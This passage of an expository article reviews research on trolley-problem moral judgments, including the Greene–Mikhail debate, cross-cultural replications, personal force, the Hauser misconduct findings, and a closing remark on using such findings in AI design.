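The best-known alternative came from Joshua Greene, who published a brain-imaging study with four colleagues in *Science* in 2001. They called a dilemma "personal" if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. By this definition, pushing a man off a bridge is personal and turning a train is impersonal. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions associated with emotion, including the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. Greene concluded that an emotional reaction leads people to reject the push, while in impersonal cases they mostly weigh harms and benefits.

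Ned and Oscar both deflect an existing threat, so both cases are impersonal and Greene's distinction gives no reason to judge them differently. The 16-point gap on the Harvard website therefore counts against the distinction, unless wording caused the gap. The distinction explains the far larger gap between Denise and Frank much better, and double effect alone seems unable to explain most of that gap.

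In *Emotion, Neuroscience, and Law* (2011), Mikhail criticized the design of Greene's 2001 study. He analyzed its 25 personal dilemmas as a lawyer would and found that 22 described purposeful battery, intentional homicide or both. Two more involved rape or sexual battery, and the last was a negligent failure to rescue. Of the 19 impersonal dilemmas, only five contained a battery, and only one of those was purposeful. The other 14 covered such things as tax evasion, insider trading and vaccination policy. On Mikhail's reading, Greene had compared responses to violent crimes, which naturally arouse more emotion, with responses to a "disorderly grab bag" of other matters. Mikhail argued that people first unconsciously classify an act as battery or murder, and then respond emotionally to that classification.

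Mikhail was right that the two sets of dilemmas differed in many more ways than Greene's definition of "personal" captures. But the overlap with criminal law doesn't show which comes first. People may recoil from violence because they have classified it as battery, or lawmakers may have prohibited battery because people recoil from violence.

Evidence from brain damage supports Greene on this point. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues, who included Hauser, Cushman and Young, tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region important for social emotions. The patients were more willing than other people to endorse personal harms that would save more lives. If emotion only followed the verdict, blunting it should not have changed the verdict. Mikhail counted this study among those that mislabelled their dilemmas, but relabelling them doesn't explain why the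 patients answered differently. He could still say that the patients recognised the battery and gave it less weight, but then emotion would be part of the judgment.

Greene gave up the original distinction. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), he and his colleagues replaced it with an account that combines the agent's intention with the way he applies force to the victim. In his 2013 book *Moral Tribes*, Greene proposed that an automatic system inspects an agent's plan and sets off an emotional alarm if it finds harm there, but tends to miss side effects. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie point out that Greene's diagrams of these plans presume the agent's goal is to save lives, which is the presumption they themselves set out to test. In *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), Greene thought that psychologists now had an approximate answer to why people accept some of these trades and reject others.

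By then both accounts involved an unconscious process that represents a plan and treats means differently from side effects. Mikhail thinks this process applies a rule that resembles a legal one, while Greene thinks it triggers an alarm that reflection may rightly override. Verdicts on trolley cases can't easily show which view is right, because a rule and a reliable alarm would produce much the same answers.

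### Can children learn the rules?

Mikhail's second argument adapts Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. If children know something that their experience could not have taught them, some of that knowledge must be innate. Hauser and colleagues give an example from English. Children learn to shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they never say "Frank is more foolish than Joe's" when they mean "than Joe is". Nobody explains this restriction to them, and linguists in Chomsky's tradition conclude that an innate principle guides them.

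Mikhail cites studies in which children of three or four distinguish acts with the same result by what the person intended, and treat hitting as a different kind of offence from breaking a convention. He thinks it unlikely that anyone has taught them the principles behind these moral judgments.

Jesse Prinz and the philosopher Chandra Sripada replied that morality differs from language in this respect, because adults seldom correct a small child's syntax but constantly correct the child's conduct. They tell children not to hit, ask how the other child feels, and punish or praise them. Children may well get enough information from this to learn the norms around them.

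In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail answered that Sripada had misunderstood what children have to learn. Parents could teach a list of commands such as "don't hit other children", but people's judgments seem to depend on a more intricate system that parents can't state. This is a good reply to the claim that children learn the rules by instruction, but a weaker one to the idea that they pick them up from examples.

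In his later paper *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail suggests that humans may share the basic prohibition of harmful battery with some other animals, while the defences, such as consent, may be distinctively human. This makes the innate part look simpler. A simple prohibition is easier to imagine as a product of evolution, but it is also easier for a child to learn, and parents do teach it.

In a 2016 article, *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues explained how people might come to think, from examples, that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Suppose that a child is choosing between two possible rules. The narrow one forbids ten ways of causing harm, and the wide one forbids the same ten plus ten ways of allowing it. If each violation the child hears about is a random draw from what the true rule forbids, any particular way of causing harm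 has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn under the narrow rule and a 1 in 20 chance under the wide one. Each example of causing harm therefore doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule. After five such examples and no others, the odds have shifted by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, though nobody has told the child that allowing harm is any different. In experiments with made-up rules, adults drew similar conclusions from the examples they saw.

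A child could learn to distinguish means from side effects in the same way, if adults mostly scold children for harm they do on purpose. This would undercut the claim that experience contains too little information. But the learner in this model must already be able to consider the narrow rule. Someone who couldn't tell a means from a side effect would never learn a rule about them, however many examples they heard. So the model needs some prior ability to represent acts, though not necessarily a specifically moral one.

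Sydney Levine argued in her doctoral dissertation at Rutgers that preschoolers already use a rule about means, and apply it to the relations between parts of a plan and not just to visible behavior such as pushing. Levine and Leslie (2022) published further evidence in *Preschoolers Use the Means-Ends Structure of Intention to Make Moral Judgments*. These findings leave less time for learning the rule, but a four-year-old has already had years of correction. The findings are stronger evidence against the view that people pick up double effect from philosophy, religion or law.

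### Double effect as a by-product

Other explanations, including Cushman and Young's account of cause and intention, involve no moral rule, whether learned or innate. Cushman and Greene (2011) similarly argued that a principle such as double effect looks complex because people's general ways of attributing cause and intention are complex, and that it persists because strong emotions support it.

Cushman (2013) proposed that people attach value directly to types of action and to the subgoals within a plan, as well as to final outcomes. Harm used as a means is a subgoal, so it has its own negative value, while a side effect counts only as part of the outcome. *Models of Morality* (Crockett, 2013) drew on decision-making research suggesting that people thinking through a chain of consequences tend to stop when they come to something very bad. In the Footbridge case, they reach the harm to the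 man before the rescue. In the Bystander case, the rescue lies on a different branch, so they can think it through without meeting the harm. Neither process evolved to judge killings, but either could produce something like the principle of double effect.

In 2014, Cushman reviewed the competing theories in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, published in *Criminal Law and Philosophy*. He accepted that the doctrine describes a consistent feature of people's judgments. He also noted that most of the theories treat it as an accident of how the mind works, which may be a reason to doubt its moral authority.

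Research on infants gives the by-product view some support. In work that Levine, Mikhail and Leslie review, one-year-olds who watch someone pull a cloth with a toy on it take the toy to be the goal and the pulling to be a means. So children have the beginnings of an act tree well before anyone asks them about right and wrong, and they use it outside morality. Mikhail can reply that representing means and ends isn't enough to judge an act wrong without a moral rule, and that the by-product theories assume a presumption of good intentions without explaining it. Cushman's theory does need the assumption that the agent acts out of concern for others. But Mikhail and his co-authors allow that children may learn this presumption from watching people help and hinder one another, and they leave open whether it is specific to morality.

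## Later tests of the findings, 2008 to 2026

### The original cases again

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which retested 28 psychological findings, included the largest replication of the Harvard verdicts. The researchers fixed their methods in advance and recruited 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Roughly half judged Denise or Frank, and the rest judged Ned or Oscar.

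| | Harvard website, 2007 | Many Labs 2, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Denise (Bystander) permissible | 89% | 71% |
| Frank (Footbridge) permissible | 11% | 17% |
| Effect size, d | 2.50 | 1.35 |
| Oscar (Man-in-front) permissible | 72% | 64% |
| Ned (Loop) permissible | 56% | 53% |
| Effect size, d | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The measure d is a standardised difference, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Both gaps reappeared but were smaller. That is a good result by the project's standards, since 13 of its 28 findings failed to replicate and the median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

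The gap between judgments of Denise and Frank shrank mainly because fewer people accepted turning the train. More than half of the participants already knew this kind of problem, but familiarity explains little of the change. Among those who didn't know it, the effect size (d) was 1.47, far below the original 2.50. Familiarity made almost no difference to judgments of Ned and Oscar.

Klein and colleagues reused the original stories about Ned and Oscar, so they also reproduced any effect of the wording. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene and his colleagues had already attributed the gap between the two cases to the phrase "heavy object", which Ned's story applies to the victim and Oscar's does not. They found no significant difference in their own version of the two cases. But 152 people judged one case and 74 the other, and with groups of that size a conventional test would more often miss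 than detect an effect as small as the one in Many Labs 2. Their null result is therefore weak evidence, but their criticism of the wording applies to both the 2007 and 2018 studies.

### The findings against Hauser

Hauser had no part in Many Labs 2, although Cushman and Young were co-authors. His absence matters because in 2010 an internal Harvard investigation found him "solely responsible" for eight instances of scientific misconduct. He resigned in 2011, after his department voted against letting him teach again.

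The federal Office of Research Integrity issued its *Findings of Research Misconduct* in September 2012, relying on Harvard's report and its own further analysis. Harvard Magazine's *Research misconduct by former Harvard professor Marc Hauser reported* describes the works concerned. The office found that Hauser had fabricated half the data in a bar graph in a 2002 paper on cotton-top tamarin monkeys. It also found that he had falsified the coding of monkeys' responses in unpublished work and misreported methods or results in two 2007 papers. He and his co-authors later replicated the findings of those two papers. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct in the settlement, but said in a statement that he had made mistakes and tried to do too much.

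None of these works is a Moral Sense Test paper. The office has authority only over research with federal health funding, so a work's absence from its list doesn't show that the work was sound. Harvard's inquiry was not limited to such research. Michael Smith, the dean, told the faculty in 2010 that the inquiry had found problems in three published papers, all on monkeys, and in five other studies that were either unpublished or corrected before publication.

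The verdicts on Denise, Frank, Ned and Oscar no longer depend on Hauser's data. The participants' explanations still come from the original team's work, because Klein and colleagues did not ask for any, but Young and Cushman coded those explanations rather than Hauser.

### What varies between countries

The Harvard sample was too American to show that people agree across cultures. Moral Machine, a website built to study the ethics of self-driving cars, provided a much broader sample because it also offered visitors the Bystander, Loop and Footbridge cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, including at least 200 from each country. Each person had judged all three cases, in random order and in one of ten languages.

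In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice the one man in the Bystander case, less willing in the Loop case and least willing in the Footbridge case. The country averages were 81%, 72% and 51%. But approval varied a good deal between countries. Americans were among the most willing of the Western populations, and the Chinese and Japanese were among the least willing of the Eastern ones, so comparing only those countries exaggerates the difference between East and West.

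In countries with large samples, the gap between Bystander and Loop was about the same size, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied even among these countries. If the first gap comes from using the man as a means, people's response to that looks fairly uniform across countries, and culture mostly affects how they respond to the push.

That reading is open to some doubt because Awad and colleagues did not include Oscar's case. Their Loop case differs from their Bystander case in both the track and the victim's role, and some participants may have doubted that one body would stop a boxcar. But they never call the man a heavy object, so the complaint about Ned's story doesn't apply to their Loop case.

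The 51% for Footbridge is far higher than the 11% and 17% in the earlier table. Visitors to Moral Machine saw two pictures and chose what the man on the bridge *should* do, rather than judging whether pushing was permissible. They were also an unusual group. Of the about 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues point to evidence that younger generations accept such sacrifices more readily. Age can't be the whole explanation, since Many Labs 2 also tested thousands of students.

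Self-selection is less of a worry for the ranking. Awad and colleagues cite a survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012) of random samples of about 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China. In all three countries, they too found more support for acting in the Bystander case than in the Loop case. Chinese respondents were less supportive than the others in every case.

Awad and colleagues looked at whether relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones, could explain the varying levels of approval. Across 23 countries, it correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 for Bystander, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. They suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, and that this harms them more where friends are hard to replace. The correlations held when they controlled for wealth, religiosity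 and individualism, but came mostly from the Asian countries, of which there were only six. If the explanation is right, people's trolley judgments depend partly on concern for their reputation, which Mikhail's rules don't include.

### Means and omissions outside the English-speaking web

Everyone in these surveys had internet access or lived in a large modern society. In *Mayan Morality* (2010), Linda Abarbanell and Hauser presented dilemmas in the Mayan language Tseltal to a rural farming community with little schooling. Like visitors to the Harvard website, the villagers judged harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect. But they did not judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions.

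According to The Psychologist, Abarbanell and Hauser thought the villagers' "highly intertwined social relations" might be the reason. In a community where everyone has obligations to everyone else, letting a neighbour die may be as bad as killing him. A comparison group of better-educated, less rural Maya did distinguish actions from omissions, so the translation or the method is less likely to explain the villagers' answers.

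A Russian version of the Moral Sense Test produced a weaker form of the same result. In *Moral Judgments in Russian Culture*, Arutyunova, Alexandrov and colleagues (2013) gave 303 people translations of the stories that Cushman and colleagues had used in 2006. Ratings differed significantly in all six pairs testing means against side effects, with effect sizes from 0.16 to 0.71. They also differed significantly in all six contact pairs, but in only four of the six action pairs. The average ratings for the means stories correlated at 0.94 with those of the English speakers, compared with 0.55 for the action stories.

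So the action principle, which most people in the 2006 study could state, seems to vary more between cultures than the intention principle, which most could not. One would expect something like this from Mikhail's theory, because people can teach, debate and change a principle they can state. But the evidence is thin. It comes from one village study and two weak pairs of stories in Russian, and Hauser co-wrote both papers.

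### Why pushing is worse

In Many Labs 2, the gap between Ned and Oscar was 11 percentage points and the gap between Denise and Frank was 54, so much of the resistance to pushing a man off a bridge probably comes from something other than the distinction between means and side effects. Cushman and colleagues had proposed physical contact as an explanation. Greene and his colleagues, who by then included Cushman, proposed personal force instead. An agent uses personal force when his own muscles generate the force that strikes the victim, as in a shove. Opening a trapdoor under a man doesn't count, because gravity makes him fall, and neither does shooting him, because an explosion propels the bullet.

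To separate the effects of physical contact, personal force and distance, researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one of four footbridge stories. In these, a man named Joe pushed the victim with his hands, pushed him with a pole, or dropped him through a trapdoor using a switch that was either beside him or some distance away. The pole removes contact but keeps personal force. Ratings did not differ significantly between hands and pole, or between the near and distant switches. But people rated using the pole significantly worse than using the nearby switch (d = 0.40). The result was the same for stories about an overloaded speedboat, where people judged pushing a passenger overboard with an oar about as bad as doing it by hand, and accelerating so that he fell off the back more acceptable.

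The victim is a means in all of these stories, but the next experiment added cases in which he is not. In one, Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off as he passes. In another, Joe has to push the man out of his way first. People judged the collision no more harshly than the Loop and Man-in-front cases, even though Joe's body knocks the man off. They judged the deliberate push more harshly. Greene concluded that personal force matters when the harm is intended and hardly matters otherwise.

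He and his colleagues then reanalysed the ratings of 19 stories from the 2006 study, on its scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory).

| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 | 0.67 |
| With personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 | 1.61 |

The difference between means and side effects is significant whether or not the agent uses personal force, though it is more than twice as large when the agent does. This weakens the suggestion, from Greene's own comparison of Loop and Man-in-front, that using someone as a means matters only when combined with something like a shove.

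Mikhail's theory does not easily explain the effect of personal force. In law, dropping someone through a trapdoor is battery just as shoving him is, so a moral grammar modelled on the law of battery gives no obvious reason to judge the trapdoor case more leniently. Greene argued that moral philosophers who defend double effect because it matches people's intuitions may have to accept personal force on the same ground, even though hardly anyone thinks that using one's muscles makes a moral difference.

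The other results fit Mikhail's account better than Greene allows. The man on the narrow footbridge does nothing to stop the trolley, so he isn't a means in the way that Frank's victim is. Greene admits that the push is necessary to the plan while the harm, strictly speaking, is not. But Mikhail argues that the wrong is the unwelcome contact, not the death. If he is right, the push belongs on the main line of the act tree, as a means, and the collision with the man on the narrow footbridge belongs on a side branch, as a side effect.

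### Personal force in 45 countries

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated Greene's experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which were grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Bago and colleagues called the evidence for an effect strong only if the Bayes factor was at least 10, meaning that the data were at least ten times more probable if the effect existed than if it didn't.

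| Cluster | Effect of personal force (d) | Bayes factor for the interaction with intention | The same, including people familiar with such dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Western | 0.29 | 150 billion | about 10³⁰ |

Personal force made the act less acceptable in every cluster, in both trolley and speedboat stories. The evidence that it interacts with intention was overwhelming in the West and inconclusive in the East. In the South, the evidence depended on which participants the researchers included and which story they used, and the speedboat story gave no clear result.

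The inconclusive result for the East isn't evidence that participants there judge differently. Bago and colleagues had planned on 1,800 people per cluster for this test but ended up with 323 in the East and 690 in the South. They excluded 81% of recruits, most often for already knowing about moral dilemmas, but also for failing attention checks or finding the stories confusing. When they included everyone, the Eastern evidence became strong for the trolley stories but not for the speedboat story.

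Bago and colleagues also found strong evidence in all three clusters that people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. They compared turning the trolley with using a switch to drop a man off a footbridge, but these acts differ in more than intention. Their participants were all online and mostly young and educated, so the Mayan study remains the better guide to small-scale societies.

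### Explanations under pressure

Researchers have retested people's verdicts much more than the claim that people can't explain them. The closest related dispute is over moral dumbfounding, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's term for condemning an act without being able to say why. In his best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many people still condemn them after an interviewer has rebutted each reason they give.

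Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, asked whether people believed the story. Many did not accept that the pair would escape harm. When the researchers counted such doubts and appeals to a moral norm as reasons, almost everyone had one. Hauser's team had discarded such answers as added assumptions, so Royzman's criticism bears on their figures too. It bears less on the contrast between the action and intention principles in the 2006 study, because Cushman and colleagues kept such answers in their count.

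Greene and his colleagues asked participants to suspend disbelief, and only 31 of 664 reported that they couldn't or wouldn't. Afterwards they asked how Joe's plan would probably turn out in real life. People who expected a worse outcome than the story described gave lower ratings, so doubts about the story may influence verdicts even in people who are trying to set them aside. Alternatively, people may have disapproved first and become pessimistic later. The effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations.

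In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of cases in different orders. Order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced whether the philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, even though knowing such principles by name should make them better than most people at explaining their verdicts.

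In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case before answering. This did not reduce the order effects, even among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue.

These results support Mikhail's distinction between operative and express principles, even among philosophers, who would be expected to know the relevant principles. If philosophers had reached their verdicts by applying a principle they already held, the order of the cases should not have changed which principle they held. But the results also raise a difficulty for the idea of a moral grammar, because a verdict that shifts with the previous question looks less like the output of a fixed rule, even though a fluent speaker may also waver over an odd sentence.

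### Real choices

In 2018, Dries Bostyn and two colleagues tested whether hypothetical answers predict behaviour. They told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to refuse to press the button as people who faced it. Answers to a set of trolley-style dilemmas predicted what people who imagined the situation said they would do, but not what people who faced it did.

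That contrast is uncertain because the difference between the two associations was not itself statistically significant. In a reply to critics, Bostyn (2019) accepted that the study was too small to settle the matter. With 275 participants, it had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

The experiment also has limited bearing on Mikhail's claims. The single mouse suffers as a side effect, so the experiment didn't compare using a victim as a means with causing harm as a foreseen side effect. And Mikhail asked what is permissible, a question people can answer sincerely without acting on their answer.

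### Use in AI research

Mikhail presented his early trolley results again in a 2017 talk on machine learning and human cognition. He later co-wrote a paper with Awad, Levine and others, *Computational Ethics* (2022), which proposes using research on human moral judgment to design AI systems. Its central idea is a computational version of reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and considered judgments to each other until they fit.

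The trolley experiments show why a system needs to learn from both people's verdicts and the reasons they give. Many people apply the distinction between means and side effects without stating it, so a system that learned only from their reasons would miss much of it. If it learned only from their verdicts, it would also pick up the aversion to personal force, and its designers would have to decide whether they wanted that.
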